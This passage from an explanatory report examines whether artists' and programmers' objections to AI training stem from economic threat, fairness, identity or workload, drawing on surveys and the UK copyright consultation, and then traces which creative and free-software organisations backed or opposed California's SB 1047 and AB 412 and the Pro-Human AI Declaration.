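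Writers with little income to lose can object strongly too. For *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), Lamb, Brown and Grossman surveyed 137 fiction writers in May 2024 and compared 54 who were both queer and disabled with 75 others. The queer and disabled writers earned a median of about $700 a year from writing, compared with $3,000 for the others. Yet 72 percent of them called AI's effects very negative, compared with 52 percent of the others. Lamb and colleagues also analysed written answers from 16 of the queer and disabled writers and found that they considered generative AI ethically unacceptable because companies had trained it on copyrighted work without authorisation.

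This is only modest evidence that fairness mattered more than economic threat. Lamb and colleagues think the writers' insecurity explains much of their pessimism, and a small income can matter a lot to someone with few other options. Lamb recruited participants through writers' chat groups and a personal Bluesky account, so many of them may already have held similar views of AI.

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that a yes-or-no question about training can't capture all these preferences. Once a company has trained a model on a picture, the artist has no direct way to control what people do with the model. The researchers propose checking consent when a user asks for an output. Software would compare the request with the rights holder's conditions and treat silence as a refusal. The French designer could then rule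 out political uses, but the proposal would do less for someone who objects to training itself. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony, whose music business could profit from selling such permissions.

### Responses to the UK consultation

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on any work they could lawfully access, unless its owner opted out. It asked the public to compare this with three alternatives and received 11,520 responses by the end of February 2025.

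The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 81 percent of respondents wanted to require licences in all cases, counting both the online form and preferences from the 1,410 emailed responses. News reports often give the figure as 88 percent, which comes from the government's earlier *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and covers only people who used the online form.

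| Option | Online form only | Online form and email |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out | 3% | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |

Neither figure measures British public opinion. Most of the responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, including many individual creators, and over 3,000 used template answers that campaigners circulated. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two options that allowed training without a licence. The government didn't ask people what they had believed before generative AI, so the consultation can't show how many changed their minds.

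The 81 percent were also asking for less change than the option's name suggests. Britain has no general fair use rule, and many of them thought the law already required licences. They mainly wanted help enforcing that law, above all a requirement that companies disclose what they had trained their models on.

Some respondents said the opt-out was impractical because an individual illustrator can't track down every copy of every picture. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected on principle, saying that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". A levy that would pay creators without giving them a veto attracted less support than a narrow exception for uses such as research. That may reflect a belief in consent, but the UK government also noted that many rights holders and AI developers prefer exclusive deals, which a levy would undercut. In March 2026 the government dropped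 the opt-out as its preferred option and said it would gather more evidence before changing the law on training.

### Whether people judge fairness in their own favour

A sceptic might say that creators call whatever benefits them fair. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) tested a version of this suspicion with an art competition for 432 people in the United States. Some participants made a picture with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and rated it, some also rated other people's pictures, and some rated pictures without making one. The makers of the ten best pictures each won $25.

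When scores decided who got paid, people overrated their own pictures, scoring them 1.7 to 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than others did. But they didn't favour themselves when asked a hypothetical question about who should own the rights, and rival contestants were more inclined to call them authors than they were themselves.

About half of the participants thought that artists whose work had trained the model should have rights over the pictures, but only a third would have given the company commercial rights. People who had made pictures mostly answered like those who hadn't, although they were somewhat less willing than the neutral judges to let the source artists copy the pictures commercially. Around half of the participants would have let anyone display or copy the pictures non-commercially, but only 9 percent would have let anyone do so commercially.

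These answers suggest that the sense of unfairness isn't limited to people who would gain from a remedy. However, Lima and colleagues had just told every participant that image generators learn from human-made work, which may have prompted sympathy for the artists. They also studied people using AI, and illustrators whose work companies had scraped might judge their own claims more generously.

### The charge of inconsistency

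Even a sincere complaint can contradict what the same person used to say. Critics who accuse programmers and artists of inconsistency are relying on an argument like this:

1. These communities said that information should be free.
2. Training is a use of information.
3. So they may not object to training.

The opening premise is true of some people but not of many others. Artists rarely said it, and even some of the hackers at the 1984 conference disagreed. The premise also treats thousands of people as one speaker. If some members of a forum defended file sharing in 2005 and others condemn AI training today, it's possible that nobody there has changed their mind.

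The premise about training is hard to deny. The BioIndustry Association, a British trade group, told the UK government that people and machines should have the same right to analyse lawfully acquired information. On that view, training falls under the access norm. Even if training is closer to reuse, it is still a use of the information.

But the conclusion follows only if "free" meant free for every use, unconditionally. People who accepted access but not reuse, or who expected reciprocity, never claimed it was. The argument also equates objecting to a use with forbidding it, whereas Molly White's examples are of people who disliked uses they had permitted. Even if someone has changed their mind, the contradiction doesn't show which view is mistaken.

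Programmers often reply to the charge by appealing to reciprocity. They shared their work expecting others to share back, and a company that sells access to a closed model doesn't do that. Critics can answer that the programmers chose the terms, and that only copyleft requires anyone to share back. The reply is therefore much stronger from someone who chose copyleft than from someone who chose the MIT licence. Some AI companies also give back free tools or open weights.

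Another reply is that scale matters, because a company copies billions of pictures while a student copies only a few. But campaigners for open access had always defended bulk copying by search engines and researchers, and a larger collection depends less on any one contributor. Scale matters more for its consequences, since crawlers can overload a server and a model's output can flood a market with substitutes. People who object to scale should therefore be able to name the harm they mean, and should accept bulk copying that doesn't cause it.

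Lost attribution is a stronger reply because so many sharing communities expected credit. The Wikimedia Foundation told the UK government that people could use its material for machine learning, but that attribution was a core principle of its licences. The best answer comes from an artist quoted in Arts Law's *Answering the AI Question*, an Australian survey in which 75 percent of respondents supported compensation. The artist said that artists have always taken inspiration from one another, and saw no need to pay for a small influence as long as people were open about how they had made a work. Painters don't list everyone they learned from. The custom of giving credit clearly covers a near copy, but it probably doesn't cover a sentence slightly influenced by millions of pages.

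People also reply that freeing information was supposed to help those with little power. Swartz wanted to take from publishers, whereas AI companies take from individuals who can't easily refuse. One engineer told Kyi and colleagues that employees couldn't stop their company from training on their code. But the open-source movement decided long ago not to discriminate between users, and restrictions may hurt the least powerful most. The UK government says large developers can more easily train in countries with looser laws, and that it's unclear how much licensing money would reach individuals. Unequal power is therefore a better argument for taxing AI companies or bargaining with them than for requiring permission.

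### Four test cases

Most disputes about AI training involve a large company that didn't ask permission, pay or give credit, so people can object without saying which of these bothers them. The table shows which objections remain when these facts change.

| Case | Nothing given back | Scale | Lost attribution | Unequal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-profit trains a fully open model | No | Yes | Yes | Slight |
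| A university mines journal articles for patterns | No, if it publishes the results | Slight | Slight, if it cites its sources | Slight |
| One person pirates a film | Yes | No | No | No |
| A company trains on permissively licensed code | Yes, but the author allowed it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the author agreed to serve all users |

If the non-profit releases its model, code and data, people who object to private gain should have little to complain about, while those who object to the lack of consent should be as unhappy as before. But a company can still sell products based on the open model. Lovato and colleagues cite a concern about "data laundering", in which academic or open-source projects collect the data and businesses profit from it. Artists sued Stability AI even though it had published its model's weights, which suggests that openness alone doesn't satisfy them, although Stability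 AI was also a business.

The university's project is a good test of how much people care about consent. Since 2014, British law has allowed researchers to copy works they can lawfully access for non-commercial data mining, without asking the owners. Few of the respondents who wanted licences "in all cases" asked the government to narrow this exception, and many considered it narrow enough already. The journal publisher RELX did want guidance stating that anyone who later sells a model trained under the exception needs licences. This suggests that many rights holders mind copying without permission less than they mind products that compete with them, which is at least as consistent with economic threat as with fairness.

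Someone who pirates a film copies a whole work without asking, paying or giving anything back. Anyone who excuses this can't consistently condemn AI training solely for lack of consent. They can still argue that one viewer barely affects a studio, makes no money from the copy and leaves the credits in place. But millions of viewers can say the same, and films are also made by artists like those who now object to AI. The law may even treat the pirate more harshly, since Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its pirated library was not. The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to people who have always opposed piracy.

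The charge of inconsistency is strongest against a programmer who let companies use code under the MIT licence and now says that no company should train on it. Hardly anyone foresaw generative AI, and the engineer who worried about his job prospects would presumably want to reconsider as the tools improve. But others build on permissively licensed code because they trust the author not to withdraw permission after coming to dislike a new kind of user. The programmer can choose stricter terms for future work, and should admit that this is a change of mind. Complaining about a missing notice is consistent with the original choice of licence, because the MIT licence always required one.

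## Identity as a cause, and how far the causes can be separated

A programmer may regret choosing the MIT licence even if they lost no income and the companies using the code kept to its terms. They may be hurt that a machine now does something they were proud of being able to do. Researchers call this identity threat, a perceived challenge to someone's skill, standing or membership of a group.

If AI threatens people's identity, some would keep objecting even after a company had asked permission, paid and given credit, because none of this makes their skill special again. They would also object when members of their own group use AI, even a hobbyist who takes nobody's customers. Concerns about money and fairness don't predict either reaction.

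Threats to identity are hard to measure separately from economic threats. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, showed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians a description of Sherlock, an AI system that recommends treatments. Their questionnaire covered loss of expert status, loss of control over the work, and a more personal threat, measured with statements such as "Using Sherlock makes me feel less unique as a person." Students felt more threatened than physicians. Identity could explain this, since students haven't yet built up the experience that sets a doctor apart, but so could economic threat, since they have whole careers to lose. The questions about expert status also included the statement that AI could replace certain specialisms, which a doctor worried only about salary would agree with.

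### Artists and their communities

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, conducted in spring 2024. Only one made a living mainly from art. Others crocheted presents for friends, gave away pottery or wrote fan fiction for charity magazines, and they valued art largely for the ties it created between people. These artists saw generative AI as what the researchers call "anti-relational", because developers take pictures without dealing with the people who made them, and users get pictures without needing an artist.

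Consent would have addressed some of the participants' objections, but not all of them. A fan artist compared scraping to tracing and thought a model trained with permission would be more ethical. Another participant agreed but still worried that such a model might produce pictures demeaning to other people. A third had once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept and felt this was "almost a type of betrayal" of writers and artists.

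These communities also police their members, as the theory of identity threat predicts. Fans publicly accuse one another of posting AI pictures, citing evidence such as the number of fingers on a hand. They sometimes accuse people who drew their pictures themselves, and some fan artists now record themselves drawing in case they need proof.

In the same interviews, though, the artists also raised an economic threat. Most had little income to protect, but they worried about illustrators and game developers who did. A threat to some members' income can therefore upset members who earn nothing, because they belong to the same group. This makes it harder to separate identity from income by checking whether amateurs object as well as professionals, a test that would otherwise look decisive.

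Taylor and colleagues recruited their 15 interviewees through Reddit and Twitter. Nine disliked generative AI and two liked it. The researchers interpreted the interviews through the work of José Esteban Muñoz, a theorist who saw queer art as collective and opposed to capitalism, so some of the emphasis on relationships may come from the researchers rather than the interviewees. The interviews show that this kind of objection exists, but not how common it is.

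*Uneven automation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, measured one part of identity, authorship anxiety, which is the worry that work made with AI is no longer one's own. It covered 2,441 art and design students at 33 Chinese institutions in June and July 2026. Average anxiety ranged only from 4.62 to 4.90 across seven fields, on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference in anxiety between fine-art and design students was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Design students used AI more often than fine-art students and found it more useful.

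If authorship anxiety were fear about jobs, it would probably have differed more between design and fine-art students, because design is closer to the commercial market. But a student's field is only a rough guide to economic risk, and one fine-art student told the researchers that AI would replace people in fine art more readily. The anxiety scale also covers uncertainty about attribution and copyright, which is partly a concern about fairness.

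The analysis included only students who used AI, so the anxiety had not stopped them from using it. In follow-up interviews, 21 of 22 students drew a line between having the idea, which they kept for themselves, and carrying it out, which they partly handed over to AI. They put the line in different places. One oil painter thought originality shrank from 100 percent to 90, 80, 50 or perhaps 30 as AI took on more of the work. The sample came largely from Hunan province, through teachers who chose to take part.

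### Programmers' sense of craft

The closest equivalent for programmers comes from a large Danish software company that had spent a year encouraging its staff to use AI. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people there. All ten software engineers described a disruption to their identity as skilled makers, compared with one of three architects and none of the three testers or five senior managers. One engineer said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". He now starts each day by coding without AI to keep the skill.

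Yet Alami and colleagues found little opposition to adopting AI. An architect who complained of being "just a prompt monkey" was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket". So a person can feel that AI threatens their identity and still welcome it, at least at work. But these employees had reasons to hide any objections. The company graded their use of AI, and a test manager thought fear of dismissal was driving that use. The engineers, whose craft AI had taken over most completely, may also have had the most reason to fear for their jobs.

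The Danish study is about using AI at work, not training it on shared code. There is no direct evidence on how craft affects programmers' views of sharing, and *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) is still only a plan to study how AI changes their professional identity. Kyi and colleagues found that programmers, writers and designers feared a loss of respect for their craft, and listed this among the problems that rules on AI can't solve. But a writer who complained about people on Fiverr calling themselves writers when they only use AI had also lost orders since AI arrived.

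### A warning from psychologists in the health service

Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, tried to isolate the effect of identity statistically. They surveyed 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service about whether they intended to use generative AI in clinical work. Three factors (how useful they thought it was, how easy to use, and what colleagues thought of it) explained 78.3 percent of the variation in intention between respondents. Adding a measure of threat to professional capabilities raised this to 78.7 percent.

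That is a gain of only 0.4 percentage points, though the effect was statistically reliable. With the other factors held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the threat scale scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on intention to use AI. One likely reason the gain is small is that people who feel threatened by AI also rate it as less useful, so the usefulness score already captures much of the difference. The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether feeling threatened makes AI seem less useful or the other way round.

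Pye and colleagues also measured threat to a person's sense of self. Each kind of threat had a reliable effect when analyzed alone, but neither did when the researchers analyzed them together, because the same people tended to score high on both. A survey of illustrators would face the same problem. Someone who has lost commissions, thinks companies stole the pictures and feels insulted by the results will score high on every measure, and no calculation can show which grievance came first.

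Not every worry about skill is an attempt to protect one's identity. Of the 146 professionals who gave reasons for not using AI, 36 mentioned threats to their professional identity, mostly a fear of losing clinical skills. Pye and colleagues point out that this fear may be a realistic judgement about the quality of care.

### Practical burden as a rival explanation

Some restrictions may have little to do with income, fairness or identity. People who run servers or review other people's code may impose them simply because they have too much work. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, examined the AI policies of 209 open-source projects. Of the 42 that banned AI contributions, 81 percent cited the burden on maintainers, 79 percent code quality and 57 percent copyright. Only 36 percent cited trust and culture in the community, and 19 percent cited ethical objections such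 as exploited labour or environmental damage.

Projects may give the reasons that are easiest to defend, so the details of their rules are better evidence of their motives. At least five projects, including Ghostty, let trusted maintainers use AI while restricting outsiders. A project that saw AI as an insult to its craft would be unlikely to exempt its most respected members. NumPy, Matplotlib and several others accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but refuse AI-written bug reports. If identity were the reason, we would expect the opposite, since programmers take more pride in their code than in their bug reports. Practical burden explains the rule, because tests can catch bad code automatically, while a person has to investigate a false bug report.

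Maintainers of other projects plainly care about more than their workload. The maintainer of XScreenSaver refuses all AI contributions and calls the program "art by humans for humans". The programming language Zig is a mixed case. Its team sees reviewing a newcomer's first change as an investment in a future colleague, and thinks the time is wasted if a model wrote the change. The wasted time is a practical burden, but it matters so much because the team wants new members.

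Bans are also uncommon. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) covers 2,000 popular GitHub repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. It found 281 AI policies, of which 83.3 percent allowed or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9 percent forbade it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites a typical compromise from the pi-mono project, which accepts code written with AI but rejects code that the contributor doesn't understand.

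Practical burden can't explain objections to training itself, which takes none of a maintainer's time.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Who should object most | When | What would satisfy them | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic threat | People whose income AI could replace | As AI becomes good enough to compete | Pay, or protection for their jobs | Professional photographers on Unsplash, news publishers |
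| Fairness | Anyone whose work a company used, paid or not | On learning that it used the work without asking or giving credit | Consent, credit, payment or a shared benefit, depending on the complaint | Stack Overflow's protesters, artists who would accept no payment if companies made no profit |
| Identity | People who define themselves by the skill or the group, hobbyists included | When AI takes over the work they are proud of, or fellow members use it | Places and roles reserved for people | XScreenSaver, fans who accuse one another of using AI |
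| Practical burden | People who run servers or review submissions | When traffic or submissions surge | Limits, filters, or help with the work and costs | curl, GitHub's limits on pull requests |

Many cases belong in more than one row. In a single vote, Codeberg's members complained about storage costs, licence laundering and the decline of cooperation. On Unsplash, professionals reacted most strongly, but amateurs reacted too.

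Lost income can't be the only cause, even allowing for sympathy with people who write for a living, because fan writers with nothing to sell also restricted their stories. If identity threat from image generators had made digital artists cut back on DeviantArt, they should have cut back on Instagram too, but they did not. The Software Freedom Conservancy has grown more welcoming of AI, which is hard to reconcile with either economic or identity threat.

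The best test of whether identity drives objections to AI is to compare people's views of AI trained with permission and AI trained without it, but there is little evidence of this kind. Some designers interviewed by Kyi and colleagues preferred tools trained on licensed or public-domain pictures, such as Adobe Firefly, to avoid legal and ethical problems. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), beginners linked their willingness to use AI features to permission and pay. Only about a tenth of the artists studied by Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein rejected every listed form of compensation. If identity were the main cause, permission and pay should matter less than these answers suggest. Nobody can yet put a percentage on each cause. Identity seems more often to strengthen objections that people already have for other reasons, though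 it may be decisive for a minority.

### A study that would separate the causes

The causes usually occur together, so researchers would have to separate them in advance. They could ask illustrators, programmers and fan writers whether a developer may train a tool on their work, and randomly vary four facts about the tool. The developer would offer the same fee every time, so that asking permission would not also mean paying more.

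| Fact that varies | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| The tool competes for the participant's customers, or serves a market where the participant sells nothing | Economic threat |
| The developer asks permission and gives credit, or does neither | Fairness |
| The tool does the part of the work the participant is proudest of, or only the chores | Identity |
| The tool's users send their results to volunteers for checking, or keep them | Practical burden |

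Four facts with two settings each make 16 versions. With 1,600 participants, only 100 would read each version, but each fact would still divide the sample into two groups of 800. Suppose 50 percent refused when the tool did the work they were proudest of and 35 percent refused when it did only chores. The 15-point gap would be the effect of identity, because the other facts would be equally common in both groups. Researchers could then check whether the gap persisted among people whom the developer had asked and credited.

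People may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. A gallery site could run a version of the experiment on actual uploads, offering each artist randomly chosen terms for AI training and recording who accepts, refuses or stops posting. This test would be stronger than the Unsplash and DeviantArt studies, which had to find comparison groups after the companies had acted.

Neither experiment would show whether anyone had changed their mind since 2022. That requires asking the same people repeatedly, as Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*. They surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021, before Stable Diffusion existed, to 2025, when 13 remained. The painters moved from resistance to practical use and then to a more reflective view of their role. Meanwhile, their concerns about copyright and creative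 labour grew, which a count of AI users alone would not have shown.

Seventeen painters are too few to compare professionals with hobbyists, and a larger study started now would have no baseline from 2021. Researchers could partly make up for this by collecting what participants wrote about copying, scraping and credit before 2022, and which licences they chose. They could then ask the same people about those norms every year. Old posts would overrepresent people who liked to argue in public, but they would at least show what those people used to believe without relying on memories that their current views may have biased.

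## Who joined and who opposed campaigns for AI safety laws

Nobody seems to have tracked whether individual artists or programmers who objected to AI training went on to support AI safety laws (laws intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI). Their organisations are easier to follow because they sponsor bills, sign letters and testify at hearings. The fullest record is from California, where the legislature debated a major safety bill in 2024 and began debating a training-data bill in 2025. Some of the same groups were involved in both.

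### Actors and open-source advocates in the fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied only to very large models. According to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, it would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. A chip that performs a million billion calculations a second would take over 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶.

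The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) explains that developers above the threshold would have had to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and keep a way to shut down their models. If a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held them liable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* also describes plans for independent audits and a public computing cluster.

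The campaign for the bill began in the AI safety movement. Fortune (2024) named the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, and Encode Justice, a youth group, among its supporters, along with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television actors, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support. Feminist groups also wrote to him in support, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

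In September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter to Newsom. "This bill is not about protecting artists—it's about protecting everyone," they wrote, as quoted by the Daily Dot. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* called the letter the first organised celebrity effort to promote AI regulation beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

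There is some reason to believe the letter. Newsom had signed laws protecting actors' digital likenesses a week earlier, and the signatories thanked him for it, so they were not seeking a concession for themselves. But actors and writers had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI, and had good reason of their own to want some check on the companies developing it. The signatories also included J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, who run productions and hire artists, so their support is weak evidence of what freelance illustrators thought of SB 1047.

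Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that more than 130 startup founders and the investor Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, asked Newsom to veto the bill because they feared it would harm innovation.

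Other opponents defended open source. The AI Alliance complained of "undue burdens" on open-source AI that would leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. IBM and Meta had launched the alliance with more than 50 other members, including the Linux Foundation, Red Hat and Stability AI, which artists were suing over Stable Diffusion. In the coalition letter published by R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, opponents conceded that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open-source model. But they predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out, because developers would be held responsible for what other people did with them.

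IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports a similar objection from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which took a joint position with the open-model developers Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Mozilla's representative thought it unreasonable to make developers assure the state that nobody would use their products in particular ways. This objection follows from the Open Source Definition, which bans restrictions on how people use a program and so leaves developers little ability to guarantee what users do.

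The objection was stronger against early versions of the bill. The coalition letter mainly objected to a "limited duty exemption", which it said would force developers to guarantee a model's safety before training began. The Assembly committee's amendments removed that exemption. The Los Angeles Times' description of the final bill refers to models that developers directly control, which also suggests that nobody would have had to shut down copies running on other people's computers. But the AI Alliance said its concerns remained.

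SB 1047 would have had almost no direct effect on free-software volunteers, such as the maintainers of curl or chardet, because they will never spend $100 million training a model. They might have lost access to future open-weight models if Meta had stopped releasing them, but that would have mattered only to those who use such models, and many volunteers didn't consider them open. When opponents of SB 1047 defended "open source", they were mostly defending companies that publish weights and businesses that build on them. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024.

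### AB 412, the artists' own bill

Artists' groups had a much more direct interest in AB 412, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. SAG-AFTRA sponsored it with the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association, which had earlier hired a lobbyist in Washington. At a press conference that March, SAG-AFTRA's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, said the law shouldn't let AI companies "harvest others' intellectual property in the dark."

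Under the last version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026), an illustrator who had registered a book of paintings with the US Copyright Office could send the registration number to an AI company and ask whether it had trained on the paintings. The company would have 30 days to search its training data for copies, including cropped or resized ones, and reply with a list. If it missed the deadline and then ignored a 30-day warning, the illustrator could sue for $1,000 for each day of delay.

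The company could keep training and would owe nothing for having used the paintings, but the illustrator would know that it had used them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) points out that finding this out otherwise takes a lawsuit. The artists suing Stability AI obtained its data only through their lawsuit.

AB 412 covered only works in the Copyright Office's records, so it was more useful to professionals than to the hobbyists and fan writers who also objected to training. It also exempted any model trained entirely on datasets that anyone can download for free. A developer that published all its training data, as the Free Software Foundation wants, would have had no requests to answer, while one that released only the weights would have had to answer them. The exemption might have covered an image generator trained only on LAION's public collection,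 presumably because artists could already search that collection themselves.

The committee's list of supporters includes the Graphic Artists Guild, the Writers Guild of America West, the comics publisher Fantagraphics, the state labour federation and over 23,000 individuals. The Muse's *Standing strong* (2026) describes artists filling the committee room in June and overflowing into the corridor for two hours.

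Creative Commons, EFF, Public Knowledge and Library Futures opposed the bill, along with R Street and technology trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress. Their reasons differed. EFF (2026) argued that nobody can reliably match millions of posts and pictures to copyright registrations, and that only large companies could afford to try. It worried in particular about independent developers who adapt existing models. Creative Commons was by then willing to use contracts to set conditions on AI companies, but it still didn't trust copyright law for that purpose.

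Part of EFF's June 1 letter was out of date ten days later, when amendments limited the bill to models in commercial use or likely to be used commercially. The amendments also required artists to supply their registration numbers, so a company would no longer have to search the Copyright Office's records. They did not address EFF's objection that only federal law may govern copyright. The law professor Pamela Samuelson had told legislators much the same at a hearing at Stanford in December 2025. She and half a dozen colleagues thought a court would probably strike the bill down, according to Politico's *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*. The Judiciary Committee's staff disagreed on the main point. They argued that the bill created a right to information and left control over copying to federal law, but admitted that a court might see a subtler conflict.

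No major AI safety group is listed as a supporter of AB 412. SAG-AFTRA had helped the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice with SB 1047, but neither group officially supported AB 412 in return. They may just have had other priorities, since such lists don't record the views of groups that didn't write to the committee.

California's A.B. 412 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and then stalled in the Senate. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, celebrated the delay as a victory for innovation and the open web. A year later the Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 12 votes to none. On August 13, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back, effectively ending its chances that session.

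### The narrower laws that passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 wrote into law safety commitments that companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Newsom signed the bill in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025* reports that companies developing the most advanced models must now publish transparency reports and send the state their assessments of severe risks, and that they may not punish employees who report dangers.

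Encode, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. Technology trade groups opposed it, though less fiercely than they had opposed SB 1047. Legislators had removed much of what opponents disliked. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* shows that they dropped the independent audits and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded models below the computing threshold. These changes weakened the open-source objection because the strictest duties would fall on companies with large revenues, such as Meta and Google, rather than on volunteers or small startups that publish open models.

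Hinton and Bengio supported New York's RAISE Act, and the AI Alliance opposed it, as it had opposed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. The role of artists' and free-software groups is much less well documented in New York and Illinois than in California. None of the three laws deals with copyright, so artists had no special stake in them.

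California again took up AI audits in September 2026, a few weeks after legislators let the artists' bill die. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that Newsom's office called the state's new standards for outside audits the first in the country.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 SAG-AFTRA joined a much broader alliance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had invited religious, labour, conservative and progressive groups to several workshops to agree on principles. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon.

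*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. It also calls for off-switches for powerful systems, legal liability for developers, and labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Its signatories include SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

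None of the declaration's principles mentions copyright, licensing or payment for creative work. The preamble mentions "creators" once, in a list of people whom AI might replace. The closest thing to the artists' demands is a right for people to access, correct and delete their personal data, including in "AI training sets". This could help actors a good deal, because recordings of their faces and voices are personal data. The declaration therefore serves SAG-AFTRA's members better than it serves illustrators, whose work usually isn't personal data.

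The call for an off-switch could also cause trouble for developers of open-weight models, who can't switch off copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The principles don't mention open source, and it is unclear whether an off-switch on each user's own copy would satisfy the signatories.

By May 2026 the signatories did not include the Free Software Foundation, the Software Freedom Conservancy, the Open Source Initiative, Creative Commons, EFF, Mozilla, the Wikimedia Foundation or the Concept Art Association. The signatory closest to a free-software organisation was FLOSS.social, a social media server for people in the movement; its treasurer signed. OpenMined, which develops open-source privacy software, also joined, as did the Demand Progress Education Fund, whose sister group Aaron Swartz helped found.

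More prominent figures from the movement signed as individuals, including Lawrence Lessig, who co-founded Creative Commons; Peter Suber, who has campaigned for open access for more than twenty years; and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind Signal, a free-software messaging app. Other signatories had quite different views on sharing. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, thinks people should be paid for their data, and Ed Newton-Rex's organisation certifies AI companies that train only with permission. People who disagreed about copyright could evidently still agree on controlling superintelligence. Steve Wozniak, who had told the hackers in 1984 that information should be free, signed the Future of Life Institute's separate call for a ban on superintelligence.

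Because complete lists exist for both AB 412 and the declaration, it is possible to check which organisations took part in both.

| Organisation | AB 412, June 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Sponsor | Signed |
| Transparency Coalition | Supporter | Signed |
| TechEquity | Supporter, through TechEquity Action | Signed |
| Concept Art Association | Sponsor | Not listed |
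| Graphic Artists Guild | Supporter | Not listed |
| Writers Guild of America West | Supporter | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, Encode | Not listed | Signed |
| Creative Commons, EFF, Public Knowledge | Opponent | Not listed |

Of the bill's three sponsors, only SAG-AFTRA appears in both columns. TechEquity campaigns on technology and inequality, and the Transparency Coalition campaigns on disclosure by AI companies, so neither represents artists. A missing signature is weaker evidence of a group's views than a signature. An illustrators' guild, for example, might agree with every principle but never have been invited to sign.

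The Future of Life Institute later helped found a more permanent group, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, sits on its steering committee with the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. No artists' union or established free-software organisation is on the committee, but one of the coalition's projects is to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", which free-software developers could help with.

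### YouTube creators and the Team Human campaign

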